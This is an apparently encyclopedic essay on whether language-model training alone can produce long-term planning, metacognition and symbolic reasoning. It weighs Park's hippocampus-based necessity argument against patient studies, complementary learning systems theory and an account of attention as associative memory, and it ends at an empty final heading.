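# Whether statistical learning alone can give AI long-term planning, metacognition and symbolic reasoning

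## The claim, its premises and its terms

A large language model is an artificial neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a text. ChatGPT and its competitors run on models of this kind. Their training is a form of statistical learning, which means picking up regularities from many examples. Few researchers now doubt that such learning can produce fluent language, but they disagree about whether it can also produce the abilities that people associate with deliberate thought (planning months ahead, noticing gaps in one's own knowledge, and applying a rule to new kinds of cases). Parts of this question are older than large language models.

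Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish two broad kinds of memory, explicit and implicit. Explicit memory, also called declarative memory, holds facts and events that a person can store after one exposure and deliberately recall, such as where she parked this morning. Its two parts are episodic memory, for particular past events, and semantic memory, for general facts and concepts. Implicit memory covers habits, associations and skills such as riding a bicycle, which usually build up through repetition and affect behaviour without deliberate recall. New explicit memories depend on the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, while habits depend heavily on the basal ganglia, clusters of neurons beneath the cortex.

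Sangjun Park (2026), in *Position*, applied this division to machines. He argued that language models learn as implicit memory does, and that such learning alone cannot produce long-term strategic planning, metacognition or symbolic reasoning. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, requires an artificial counterpart of the hippocampus. His necessity claim is that the three functions cannot arise without an explicit memory system that ordinary training does not supply. The opposing sufficiency view is that ordinary training can build whatever mechanisms these functions need, including a fast memory for the text a model is currently reading.

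### How a language model learns and answers

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through many layers of arithmetic that use the network's weights, which are numbers set during training and normally fixed during use. A large model has billions of weights.

At the start the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, reads off the probability p that the network gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty, the loss, usually L = −ln p. A probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3 and a probability of 0.9 only about 0.1. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a short way down its slope:

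w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The program repeats the procedure over trillions of tokens, and the weights gradually come to encode the regularities of the text.

Most current language models are transformers, which are distinguished by their use of attention. As the network processes a token, attention compares that token's vector with the vectors of earlier tokens, converts the comparisons into fractions that sum to one, and mixes in information from each earlier token in proportion. This allows information from a name near the beginning of a paragraph to be used in processing a pronoun near the end. A model's context is the text and other input it can read at one time, including its own output. If a user defines an invented word and then asks a question that contains it, the model can often answer correctly without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning,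 and Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, say that it results from next-token training and did not have to be programmed.

Each run through the layers does a limited amount of computation. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which it can read back before answering. Developers strengthen this behaviour with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts many problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This still counts as statistical learning because it uses gradient descent, with a reward in place of the prediction loss.

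### Park's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Language models learn in the way that human implicit memory does.
2. In humans, long-term strategic planning, metacognition and symbolic reasoning depend on hippocampal explicit memory.
3. That dependence carries over to machines.

The first premise rests on four similarities between habit learning and gradient descent. Both are gradual, since a habit takes many repetitions and a single gradient step barely changes a weight. Both rely on dense codes, in which each item involves a large share of the units and each unit takes part in many items. By contrast, in the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that receives incoming experience, only a tiny fraction of the cells respond to any one event. Both are also driven by error, since dopamine signals train habits through the gap between expected and actual reward, and gradient descent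 changes nothing without a loss to reduce. Park points out, however, that people remember information whether their predictions were right, wrong or absent. Finally, both are automatic, since the system uses what it has learned without having to look it up separately.

Another theory from neuroscience, Complementary Learning Systems, supports a rival view of the same networks. James McClelland and two colleagues put it forward in 1995. It pairs a fast-learning hippocampus with a slow-learning neocortex and treats neural networks as counterparts of the neocortex. If that is right, a language model already has semantic memory and lacks only the episodic part of explicit memory. Park disagrees. He cites findings that models that have learned "A is B" often fail to retrieve "B is A", that further training on new data degrades what they learned earlier, and that irrelevant text in the context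 disrupts their recall of facts. He also ran some trials with ChatGPT-5, a system from 2025, which gave 120 as the sum of 108 ones, although it correctly added half as many. Park offers these trials as illustrations, and a handful of chosen failures can't show how often such errors occur.

Park supports the second premise mainly with evidence from patients with damage to both hippocampi, whose difficulties he takes as causal evidence that the functions require the hippocampus. He gives much less support for the third premise, although his conclusion about machines depends on it. He appeals to substrate independence, the principle that cognitive functions come from the operations a system performs, whatever its material. He cites work in which researchers copied the wiring of a roundworm and a fruit fly into artificial agents and obtained behaviour much like the animals', and he observes that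 the human brain is the only working example of these abilities.

Even if copying the hippocampus would give a machine all three functions, it would not follow that nothing else could. Substrate independence may even support the opposing view, because if only the operations matter, a transformer that came to perform them would qualify, whatever learning rule had shaped it. Park calls the hippocampal blueprint "a promising pathway" and does not claim here that it is the only one.

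Park says more about an obvious difficulty, which is that language models already do many things far beyond human implicit memory. Human habit learning has little data to work with, and each failed trial uses up an animal's energy and sometimes kills it. A model reads more text than any person could, and it can fail in simulation without harm to itself. Scale therefore lets implicit learning handle tasks for which people need explicit memory. Park grants that reinforcement learning can even surpass people where the possible actions are finite and answers are easy to check, as in formal mathematics. He expects the advantage to run out where actions are open-ended or answers are hard to check.

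This account is coherent, but it makes the claim hard to test. On this account, a failure shows that explicit memory is missing, while a later success on the same task may show only that developers have added similar examples to the training data. Park sees this problem and proposes testing models on skills that their developers have deliberately withheld from training.

The preprint and conference versions of the abstract both state that the three functions "cannot arise solely from implicit statistical learning", but they differ in other claims. The conference version is more modest about how much explicit memory matters. The preprint's title calls hippocampal explicit memory "the Cornerstone for AGI", while the International Conference on Machine Learning page for *Position* has "a Cornerstone to Human-Level AI" and describes explicit memory as "instrumental" to progress. The conference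 version is also more modest about the likeness to human memory. It describes a "notable resemblance" to the implicit memory of the basal ganglia, whereas the preprint calls the learning mechanism of language models "highly analogous" to human implicit memory. The conference version is bolder in one respect, because its subject is artificial neural networks in general.

### The three functions in testable form

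Nobody can test that sentence without definitions that apply equally to a person and a machine.

Long-term strategic planning is choosing present actions to reach a distant goal, keeping track of the goal and the unfinished parts over many steps, and revising later steps when something changes. A couple organising a wedding do this when the venue cancels and they work out which other bookings have to move. An experimenter can test for it by changing one condition partway through a long task and checking whether all the steps that depend on it, and only those, change. Park's standard is writing a 1,000-page book or completing a year-long project split into daily tasks. He accepts that models already plan within the limits of their context, which he compares to human working memory.

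Metacognition is monitoring one's own knowledge and thinking, and using the result to control what one does. Someone who realises at the bus stop that she cannot remember locking the door, and turns back, does both. A test of metacognition must therefore measure whether a system is more confident when its answers are right than when they are wrong, and whether it acts on that confidence by checking, asking or declining to answer. Park also wants the system to keep track of where its knowledge came from, and he blames the lack of such records for hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact.

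Symbolic reasoning is applying rules to variables regardless of which items fill them. A child who learns that the player to the dealer's left goes first can use the rule at any table, because "the dealer" stands for whoever is dealing. The test is to fill a variable with items the system has never encountered in that position and measure whether its accuracy drops.

These definitions describe behaviour, and a defender of the necessity claim may reply that the wrong mechanism can produce the right behaviour. Park makes this reply about metacognition. He accepts that recent models are excellent at correcting themselves and at matching their confidence to their accuracy when they write out their reasoning, but he interprets both as patterns that training has instilled, with no awareness of an internal state behind them. He may be right, but if a defender could dismiss any performance this way,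 no experiment on behaviour could count against the claim. A defender who makes this reply therefore needs independent evidence about what happens inside the network.

### What "alone" leaves out

A good deal of the disagreement turns on the word "alone" (the abstract has "solely"), which can exclude at least three different things.

"Alone" may exclude any learning rule other than gradient descent. Park's proposals for building an explicit memory suggest this reading, since he writes that such a memory must learn without prediction error and so will need another method, such as Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections between units that are active together. *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025) bears on this sense of the word. It argues mathematically that, under certain geometric constraints, the smooth adjustments of gradient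 training drive a network towards a small set of discrete algebraic pieces, which then combine into solutions of larger problems. The proof shows that symbolic structure can emerge under its assumptions, but it leaves open whether any actual language model meets them.

"Alone" may instead exclude written steps, so that the weights have to produce the answer directly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, imposed this condition in December 2025 by having models solve easy mathematics problems in a single forward pass, one run through the layers. He expressed their ability as a time horizon, the time a person typically needs for problems that the model solves half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, and Greenblatt warns that measurements on real people would be better. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier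 AI Models* extended the work to 43 benchmarks and to newer models such as GPT-5.5. Park imposes a similar condition in one of his proposed tests, where the model must track a changing situation without writing down its state. Otherwise, he says, the task would become a chain of automatic rule applications.

Finally, "alone" may exclude an external store, a memory outside the model's weights and context that a system can write to and read from later. Many commercial systems have one. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a database and pastes what it finds into the model's context. Park does not accept this as explicit memory. He compares it to an external hard drive on which text piles up without being reorganised, and he objects that the system must choose what to keep when it first encounters the information, although it is rarely clear then what will be useful later.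 The model also has no access to the database's contents until a search puts them into the context, which Park thinks prevents real metacognition.

Suppose a model manages the refurbishment of a school over a year, and the school opens on time. The model's context holds about a week's work, so it writes notes to a file every evening and reads them back every morning. Whether statistical learning alone has produced long-term planning here depends on what "alone" means. If it refers to the learning rule, the answer is yes, because only gradient descent changed the weights, and the model learned in training to keep useful notes. If "alone" rules out written steps, the case doesn't show whether the model could plan without them, because it wrote all year. If "alone" rules out an external store, the answer is no, and the necessity claim would gain some support if the same model failed without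 its file.

Park cannot simply accept that last conclusion, however, because he has already ruled that a store of retrieved text is not explicit memory. He would have to say either that the model planned for a year without explicit memory, which contradicts his claim, or that what it did was not really planning. He is therefore claiming much more than that models need notes, and his claim is easier to refute.

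### Older forms of the dispute

The argument about symbols goes back to the neural networks of the 1980s. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that these networks could not be models of the mind because they lacked systematicity. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", but a network could learn one without the other. A symbolic system is systematic by design because it builds both sentences from the same parts with the same rules. According to Griffiths and colleagues, two common replies are that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, and that people can be less so.

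Gary Marcus made a related point in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He described a simple network trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples, which all end in 0. When given an odd number, the network failed to copy the final 1. A person immediately sees that the rule is to repeat the input, whatever it is. The network had learned how particular units go together, but not an operation over a variable.

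Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, holds a view closer to Park's than either of these arguments, which were not about memory systems. Since the 1990s he has divided the mind into implicit processes, which are associative and hard to put into words, and explicit processes, which are deliberate and often follow rules. Sun's *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024) matches language models with implicit processes, particularly intuition, because both work by association and similarity, exploit statistical patterns, and develop through repeated experience without reliably following rules. His *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024) adds that human implicit processes can also manage some symbol manipulation, so the limited symbolic skill of language models is no reason to credit them with anything more.

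That argument depends on the word "limited", which Sun uses cautiously. Sun answers "maybe" to whether larger models might one day capture all symbolic processing, and recalls that Hubert Dreyfus was wrong to predict that computers without intuition would never beat the best chess players. He would still want a separate symbolic system, partly because people could inspect and control it more easily. That is a reason to prefer such a system, and it would hold even if the system proved unnecessary for symbolic processing.

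### The sufficiency view at its strongest

The best case against Park starts from the point that gradient descent is gradual and error-driven, but the mechanism it builds need not be. Natural selection is far slower and stores no record of single events, yet it produced the hippocampus, which does. A transformer's weights change slowly during training, but its attention can then pick up a fact from the context after one exposure and retrieve it much later in the text, with no prediction error or weight change. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that attention can serve as memory addressing, which a conventional computer uses to look up what is stored at a given location. With a chain of thought, the model can also store intermediate results and return to them. If this is right, Park's first premise could be true of training but false of the trained model.

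In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary training leads networks to encode a sentence as a set of fillers in roles, such as "dogs" in the role of subject. They replaced a network's internal representations with vectors computed from an explicit filler-and-role equation, and the network's behaviour changed little if at all. They report such structure in small networks and in seven language models. When they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the network behaved as if the sentence were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This answers Fodor and Pylyshyn more directly than it answers Park, because it concerns the text a model is currently processing. It does not address memory that outlasts the context, planning or metacognition.

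Holders of the sufficiency view need not claim that every network will succeed given enough data. Griffiths and colleagues concede that new architectures alone did not fix the old failures, and that even perfectly systematic training data does not guarantee systematic behaviour. Much of the improvement they describe came with scale and with meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks until it learns new ones quickly. They also stress that the successful networks learned from data generated by symbolic systems, including human language and computer code. The necessity claim is about whether gradient training can produce the abilities in question at all. A critic could well be right that the models rely on structure that human explicit memory put into the text, but that would be a point about where the abilities come from.

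The necessity claim is that no system can have these functions without a separate explicit memory. One clear counterexample for any of the three would refute it, but no number of failures by present models could establish it. One success for each function would establish the sufficiency view, provided that wide coverage of similar training examples cannot explain those successes.

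## What patients and brain studies show about memory and thought

Park's second premise is about people, so studies of patients can test it. If long-term planning, metacognition and symbolic reasoning all depend on the hippocampus, people with damage to both hippocampi should have serious trouble with all three. Such people usually have amnesia and form few lasting memories of events, although many keep normal intelligence and the general knowledge they had before. They are rare, so most studies include only a handful, and researchers refer to them by initials or codes.

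### Imagining and planning

Park appeals to H.M., the best known of these patients, who became amnesic after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. But the evidence about H.M.'s view of the future is anecdotal, because nobody published a formal study of it, as Mullally and Maguire (2014) note in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*. For example, when someone asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial".

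Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) ran the first systematic test, reported in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*. They studied five men who had become amnesic as adults and whose damage appeared to be limited to the hippocampus. Each man heard ten short cues, seven for invented scenes, such as lying on a tropical beach, and three for his own future, such as next Christmas, and described what he imagined. The researchers scored the richness of each description from 0 to 60, based on its detail, the speaker's own ratings and a scorer's judgement. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) gives the averages as 27.5 for the patients and 45.1 for ten healthy men of similar age and IQ. On a separate scale of spatial coherence, from −6 (completely fragmented) to +6 (completely integrated), the patients averaged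 0.1 and the healthy men 3.7.

Later work ruled out some simple explanations. According to Mullally and Maguire, the patients could vividly imagine single objects but could not assemble a scene even when given all its parts. Seven new patients showed the same difficulty. Another team found that amnesic patients could tell detailed stories about drawings, so a general problem with storytelling is unlikely to be the cause.

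Some patients are exceptions. P01, who was in the original group, had lost nearly half the volume of each hippocampus and had virtually no reliable memories of his own life, yet he scored near the top of the healthy range. Maguire and colleagues then tested Jon, who has developmental amnesia, a condition caused by damage at birth or in childhood. His hippocampi were also about half the normal size, but his richness score of 42.8 was well within the healthy range, and his scenes were coherent.

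HC, a young woman with developmental amnesia, is a more disputed case. Kwan and colleagues reported in 2010 that she had difficulty imagining her future. Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem (2011), in *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, gave her the test that Jon had taken and found no difficulty. She scored 47.5, against an average of 48.1 for 14 healthy women. The researchers suspect that the earlier test was hard for other reasons, since it used single-word cues such as "coffee" and required events from a set future period. They also rescored HC's three personal scenarios by the earlier method and again found no significant difference. But she gave about a quarter fewer details specific to the imagined event than the healthy women did, and a comparison based on one patient and three scenarios could easily miss a real deficit of that size.

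Larry Squire and colleagues raised a broader challenge in 2010, when they reported that patients with hippocampal damage could imagine the future normally. Mullally and Maguire reply that these patients were not really amnesic, because their memory was only slightly and not significantly worse than the comparison group's. Their objection is reasonable, although Maguire co-wrote the 2007 study and is therefore a party to the dispute.

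Together, the results suggest that hippocampal damage in adulthood usually impairs the ability to imagine scenes. But planning involves more than imagining a scene, since someone can picture next Christmas in detail without having worked out who will cook. Planning may not even require imagining a scene, because people can draw up a rota without picturing anything.

The two-step task is closer to planning. A participant's first choice usually leads to one of two situations and occasionally to the other, and a second choice there may bring a reward. If a reward follows one of the unusual transitions, a participant who just repeats rewarded choices will make the same first choice again, while one who plans with a model of the task will switch, because the other first choice leads to the rewarding situation more often.

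Vikbladh and colleagues gave this task and a spatial memory test to healthy people and to patients who had had the front part of a temporal lobe surgically removed. According to *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, healthy people who used more model-based planning also relied more on remembering where things were relative to boundaries. Differences in intelligence did not explain this link, which was significantly weaker in the patients. This suggests that planning and spatial memory normally rely on some of the same processes in the hippocampus. But the weaker correlation doesn't by itself show that the patients planned badly, and the surgery also removes tissue outside the hippocampus.

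*Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* cites more direct evidence from a rodent experiment, in which temporarily silencing part of the hippocampus selectively impaired model-based planning in a two-step task. In the paper's own study, participants travelled between planets in a story, and the strongest brain signals of model-based planning were in the left hippocampus. In earlier studies with abstract shapes and no story, the hippocampal signals were too weak to pass the usual statistical correction. The hippocampus may therefore matter most when a problem has a spatial layout.

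None of these tasks is close to Park's standard of a project lasting a year. Over that time, an amnesic person faces a more basic problem, which is forgetting the plan. HC finished high school, completed a year at technical college and was working towards a culinary degree when Hurley and colleagues tested her. Schools and colleges do much of the planning for their students, so her record is weak evidence about her ability to plan on her own. But it does suggest that someone with severe amnesia can sustain a long project when other people and institutions provide the structure.

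### Knowing what one knows

The evidence on metacognition is thinner. Park relies largely on research into the feeling of knowing, the sense that one would recognise an answer one cannot currently recall. One of his sources links such judgements to particular neural components, and another argues that they require explicit monitoring and control. A third ties the accuracy of people's judgements about themselves to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. This may count against him, because an ability that depends on the prefrontal cortex need not depend on the hippocampus. The patient evidence he describes in defending the causal claim concerns goal-directed behaviour and imagining the future. To extend the claim to metacognition, he would need to show that hippocampal damage makes people worse at judging what they know, beyond reducing how much they know.

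The imagination studies provide incidental evidence about self-monitoring, because they asked patients to assess their own mental images. The men in the 2007 study reported that their scenes were in pieces, which was correct as far as anyone could tell. Mullally and Maguire quote one patient as saying, "There is no scene in front of me here." Yet the men rated the vividness of their scenes and their sense of being present in them about as highly as healthy participants did, while scorers gave their descriptions an average of 3.9 out of 10 for quality, against 7.1 for the healthy group. Their self-monitoring was therefore only partly accurate. HC and Jon considered their scenes coherent, and Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who have never visualised a scene normally have nothing to compare their efforts with.

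Source-tracking, which Park includes in metacognition, seems to need episodic memory almost by definition. A patient who remembers a fact but not the episode in which she learned it can only guess at its source. She may still be able to judge whether the fact is likely to be right, which is a separate ability.

### Reasoning and schooling

Developmental amnesia is especially hard to reconcile with the claim about reasoning. Patients who have it went through school with damaged hippocampi, so they can't be relying on skills they acquired before the damage. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described such children in 1997 and found that their "speech and language competence, literacy, and factual knowledge" lay in the low average to average range (quoted in Warren, Roembke and colleagues, 2020, *Cross-Situational Statistical Learning of New Words Despite Bilateral Hippocampal Damage*). One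 patient, Jon, attended a normal school and has an IQ of 114.

HC's scores show that a person can reason normally despite a severely impaired memory. On tests where the population average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, she scored 109 for IQ, 102 for mathematical reasoning and 99 for numerical operations. Her general memory score was 49, more than three standard deviations below average. When asked to redraw a practised pattern of nine lines after a delay, she drew none of them.

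Amnesic adults do well on some reasoning tasks too. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) asked patients with damage to both hippocampi to work out how events might have gone differently. On two tasks that did not draw on their own past, the patients did about as well as healthy participants, although the researchers noticed a subtle difference between the groups.

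Other results favour Park. Someone who sees a woman walking a distinctive dog on Monday and a man walking the same dog on Tuesday may conclude that the two people know each other. Psychologists call this associative inference. Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, review studies in which damage to the hippocampus or the surrounding region seriously impaired associative inference in people and rodents. The patients typically still remembered each pairing but failed to connect them. In rodents, hippocampal damage also impaired transitive inference, which is concluding that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C.

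These findings are compatible with HC's scores if the hippocampus matters mainly for joining facts learned on separate occasions. The information needed to solve a mathematics problem is usually all on the page, apart from rules the solver has practised for years. Symbolic reasoning of that kind seems to survive hippocampal damage reasonably well, but reasoning that has to draw on separate experiences does not.

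Park's own claims create a further difficulty for his account. He says mathematical and logical reasoning rely on semantic memory. But when he discusses language, he cites the 1997 study of developmental amnesia as evidence that semantic memory remains intact when hippocampal damage impairs episodic memory. If both claims are true, hippocampal damage should spare much of reasoning, as it did in HC's case.

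### Two ways to explain the exceptions

A defender of Park's premise can reply that P01, Jon and HC still have about half of each hippocampus. Mullally and Maguire report that when P01 imagined scenes in a brain scanner, activity rose in the remaining part of his right hippocampus. Jon's remaining hippocampal tissue was active when he recalled the few events he remembers from his life. That much tissue might be enough to imagine a scene or learn ordinary schoolwork, but too little to store each day's events.

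This explanation fits P01 well but is less convincing for children. Hurley and colleagues cite a study of 21 children who had suffered a shortage of oxygen around birth and had varying amounts of hippocampal damage. The children recalled recent events poorly, but even those who had lost the most hippocampal volume could construct imaginary scenes. If leftover tissue made this possible, one would expect the children with the least of it to struggle most.

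Hurley and colleagues ultimately favour another explanation, that people with developmental amnesia build scenes from general knowledge. HC had no memory of visiting a circus, but she knew what circuses contain and could describe one. Jon said picturing things was hard work and that he had practised it for years, starting from one point and filling in the details. P01, by contrast, said scenes came to him instantly, so the exceptions may not all have the same cause.

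These explanations have different consequences for Park's claim. If spared tissue explains the exceptions, the hippocampus may still be necessary. If general knowledge explains them, a person without a working hippocampus can describe a plausible future in detail using semantic memory alone. Park could correctly respond that semantic memory is a form of explicit memory, but his claim would then no longer be about the hippocampus and would depend on whether a language model has semantic memory.

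### Patients who cannot pick up patterns

The patient studies also bear on Park's first premise, which likens the training of a language model to implicit memory. He supports it partly by arguing that people detect statistical patterns automatically and without awareness. Habits and skills largely survive hippocampal damage, so if statistical learning relied entirely on the same kind of memory, it should survive too.

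People with amnesia often do poorly at statistical learning. In a typical experiment, participants watch or listen to a stream of shapes, syllables or tones without being told that certain items tend to occur together. Healthy people often find the recurring groups familiar after a few minutes. Singh and Schapiro describe two studies that compared amnesic patients with healthy participants on several such tasks. The patients performed at or near chance. Warren and colleagues give a more favourable account of the earlier research. They report that one patient with extensive brain damage performed at chance, but that patients in a larger group performed above chance, often in the lower part of the healthy range.

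Warren and colleagues ran their own test with three amnesic patients and twelve healthy participants, who had to learn eight invented words. On each trial, participants heard one word, saw two unfamiliar objects and chose the one the word seemed to name, without being told whether they were right. The correct object always appeared with its word, while any particular wrong object appeared with it only 14.3 per cent of the time, so participants could work out the meanings only over many trials. Two of the three patients learned words, though less well than the healthy participants.

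How well amnesic patients learn a pattern seems to depend on the type of pattern. In one common task, people press a key as quickly as they can each time a signal appears in one of several positions. Amnesic patients learn the sequence as well as healthy people if each position predicts the next, but less well if the next position depends on the last two or more. They still perform above chance in the harder case, probably because motor regions and the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, do much of the learning.

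Singh and Schapiro acknowledge that the studies using streams of stimuli usually tested familiarity afterwards, so patients may have learned the patterns and then forgotten them before the test. The repeated choices in the word-learning task avoid some of this problem, but only three patients were tested. The hippocampus probably helps with statistical learning without being strictly necessary for it, which undermines any simple division between implicit statistical learning and explicit memory.

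### Two pathways through the hippocampus

A brain structure known for recording single events also helps to detect patterns across many, even though the two jobs require memories to be handled in opposite ways. A driver has to keep today's memory apart from yesterday's to remember where she parked today, but she has to combine them to learn that the north side of the car park fills up first.

Anna Schapiro and colleagues proposed an answer in a neural network model of the hippocampus called C-HORSE, short for Complementary Hippocampal Operations for Representing Statistics and Episodes. In the model, each job has its own pathway. Both pathways start in the entorhinal cortex, through which information enters the hippocampus, and reach a region called CA1.

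The longer route, the trisynaptic pathway, runs through the dentate gyrus and a region called CA3 before it reaches CA1. In the dentate gyrus only 1 to 2 per cent of the cells fire at a time, so even similar events activate mostly different cells. The connections in CA3 change quickly, so they can store an event after one exposure and later reconstruct it from a fragment. The shorter route, the monosynaptic pathway, goes straight from the entorhinal cortex to CA1. Its connections change more slowly, and similar events activate overlapping groups of cells. Accumulating experiences reinforce the features they share, so this pathway learns regularities over minutes or hours.

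An experiment in mice supports this division. Nakashiba and colleagues blocked the connection from CA3 to CA1, which cuts off the longer route. The mice were then poor at learning from a single electric shock that a place was dangerous, but over several days they learned the position of a hidden platform in a pool as quickly as normal mice. Singh and Schapiro also cite a patient with damage specifically to the dentate gyrus who still succeeded at statistical learning. They add that more work is needed to separate the pathways' contributions. Schapiro helped create the model, and their review is sympathetic to it.

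If C-HORSE is roughly right, Park's blueprint leaves out one of the two routes through the hippocampus. The artificial memory he specifies has sparse codes, storage after one exposure and recall from partial cues, which are all features of the longer route. The shorter route learns gradually and has overlapping codes, which are two of the four features he uses to identify gradient descent with habit learning. Those two features therefore can't show that a network resembles the basal ganglia rather than part of the hippocampus. That argument would have to depend on the other two, error-driven learning and automatic use.

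The shorter route may even contribute to inference. If a learner sees the pairs A–B and B–C many times in mixed order, overlapping codes can come to represent A and C more similarly, so the two are already linked when the learner needs to connect them. Singh and Schapiro report behavioural experiments in which signs of such integration appeared only after mixed presentation, as the model predicts. They think the hippocampus probably also supports inference in other ways, such as retrieving separate memories and comparing them. Still, at least some of the inference that amnesic patients lose may come from gradual statistical learning.

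### Is a language model like the neocortex?

C-HORSE grew out of complementary learning systems theory, which describes the same conflict at the level of the whole brain. According to the theory, new learning can disrupt old knowledge in any network that stores many facts in the same connections. For example, if a network has learned the opening hours of every shop in a town and is then trained intensively on one shop that opens at noon, the shared connections shift to fit the new fact, and its answers about other shops become less accurate. The network can avoid this by learning slowly and mixing new examples with old ones until the connections fit them all. The theory holds that the neocortex learns this way, while the hippocampus stores new events immediately in separate codes that don't disturb existing knowledge.

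Park agrees that an intelligent machine needs something like a hippocampus, but he cannot accept the likeness between language models and the neocortex without weakening his argument. Accepting it would mean that the models have semantic memory, which he says reasoning relies on. A defender of the sufficiency view could then accept his account of human reasoning and still expect language models to reason. He therefore has to deny that they have semantic memory at all.

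Several of Park's reasons are weaker than they look. He argues that people, unlike networks, can learn without a prediction error. But in complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus provides this kind of immediate memory, so a neocortex working alone would be expected to lack it, as a language model does. Park also argues that further training erodes a model's earlier knowledge, whereas the neocortex is naturally stable. The theory attributes that stability to slow learning on mixed examples, and predicts that intensive training on new material alone will erode earlier knowledge.

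Park also considers findings that the internal representations of language models resemble human judgements of meaning and help to predict brain activity. He gives these findings little weight because simple statistics can produce similar structure. Word2vec, an early system that learned only from which words occur near one another, represented words so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". This shows that rich structure doesn't require explicit memory as Park understands it, but the structure could still be semantic, since on the rival theory the neocortex acquires semantic knowledge by slowly extracting regularities.

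Park's best argument concerns how people can use what they know. A child who has mastered addition can subtract fairly well, with little practice, once someone explains that subtraction is addition in reverse. Park doubts that a network trained only on addition could do this. Besides the failures to reverse "A is B", he points out that models often fail to combine two connected facts even when they can recall each one. If such failures persist however models are trained, they would be good evidence that models lack something central to human semantic memory. Only experiments on models can show whether the failures persist, because no patient study bears on that question.

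### From brains to machines

Park is right that lesions provide causal evidence, which brain scans alone do not. He strengthens the case with animal experiments that used light to control particular cells. Silencing CA1 stopped animals from retrieving old memories, and activating a chosen group of cells in the dentate gyrus produced false ones. These experiments show that the hippocampus plays a causal role in remembering, which no one in this debate denies, but they don't establish that it is needed for metacognition or symbolic reasoning.

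Even a perfect lesion study would have limited bearing on machines, because it shows only that a part is necessary given how the rest of the system is arranged. A petrol engine stops if a mechanic removes its spark plugs, but a diesel engine has none, because it ignites its fuel by compression. Someone who had studied only petrol engines could reasonably conclude that an engine must ignite its fuel somehow, but not that it needs spark plugs. By the same reasoning, the patient studies suggest that a capable planner needs some way to keep hold of its plan and connect things it learned at different times. In a transformer, attention might do part of this.

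Adults who lose hippocampal tissue have brains that developed to rely on it, and most of those tested could no longer construct scenes. Jon and HC, who have developmental amnesia, grew up with the damage and learned to do the task anyway, perhaps by another route. A language model is more like Jon and HC, because it was trained without a hippocampus from the start. The comparison is imperfect, since they still have half of their hippocampal tissue and the rest of a human brain. But what adults lose after an injury is a poor guide to what a system could learn if it had never had the damaged part.

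## What theory says a trained network can store and compute

The necessity claim assumes that a language model has nothing like the fast memory that amnesic patients lose. The model's weights stay fixed while it processes text, so they don't provide such a memory. But attention also retains information, and its arithmetic closely resembles models of memory from the 1970s.

### Attention as a memory

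For each token, attention computes three vectors by multiplying the token's current vector by three trained matrices. The key serves as an address, the value carries content, and the query describes what the current token needs from earlier ones. Attention compares the query q with every stored key k and returns a weighted mixture of the stored values v:

weight on item i = exp(s(q·kᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(q·kⱼ))

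output = Σᵢ (weight on item i) × vᵢ

Here q·k is the dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the scale s sets how much the best match outweighs the others.

Suppose a text states that Anna lives in Oslo and Ben lives in Lima, and is followed by a question about where Anna lives. The key for Anna's city is (1, 0), the key for Ben's is (0, 1), the query is (0.9, 0.1) and the scale is 5. The query's dot products with the two keys are 0.9 and 0.1, or 4.5 and 0.5 after scaling. Their exponentials are about 90 and 1.6, so Oslo gets a weight of 0.98 and Lima 0.02. The model has retrieved the right fact after one exposure, even though the query matched the key only approximately.

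The standard formula sets s to 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in a key. For keys with two entries, s is about 0.71, which would give Oslo a weight of only 0.64. Training can make up the difference by lengthening the vectors, so the model learns how sharply to retrieve. Crowding also weakens retrieval. If a thousand other facts shared Ben's key, Oslo's weight would drop from 0.98 to about 0.05.

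*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much such a memory can hold by comparing the signal from the wanted item with the noise from all the others when the keys are random. Without the exponential step, the ratio of noise to signal is about N/d for N stored items and d entries per key, so with 128 entries per key the noise equals the signal after only 128 items. With the exponential step, the noise doesn't equal the signal until about 900 million items, by the paper's formula. But real keys aren't random. Similar sentences tend to produce similar keys, so a model that reads a hundred nearly identical invoices may confuse them long before reaching that limit.

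### Comparisons with the brain

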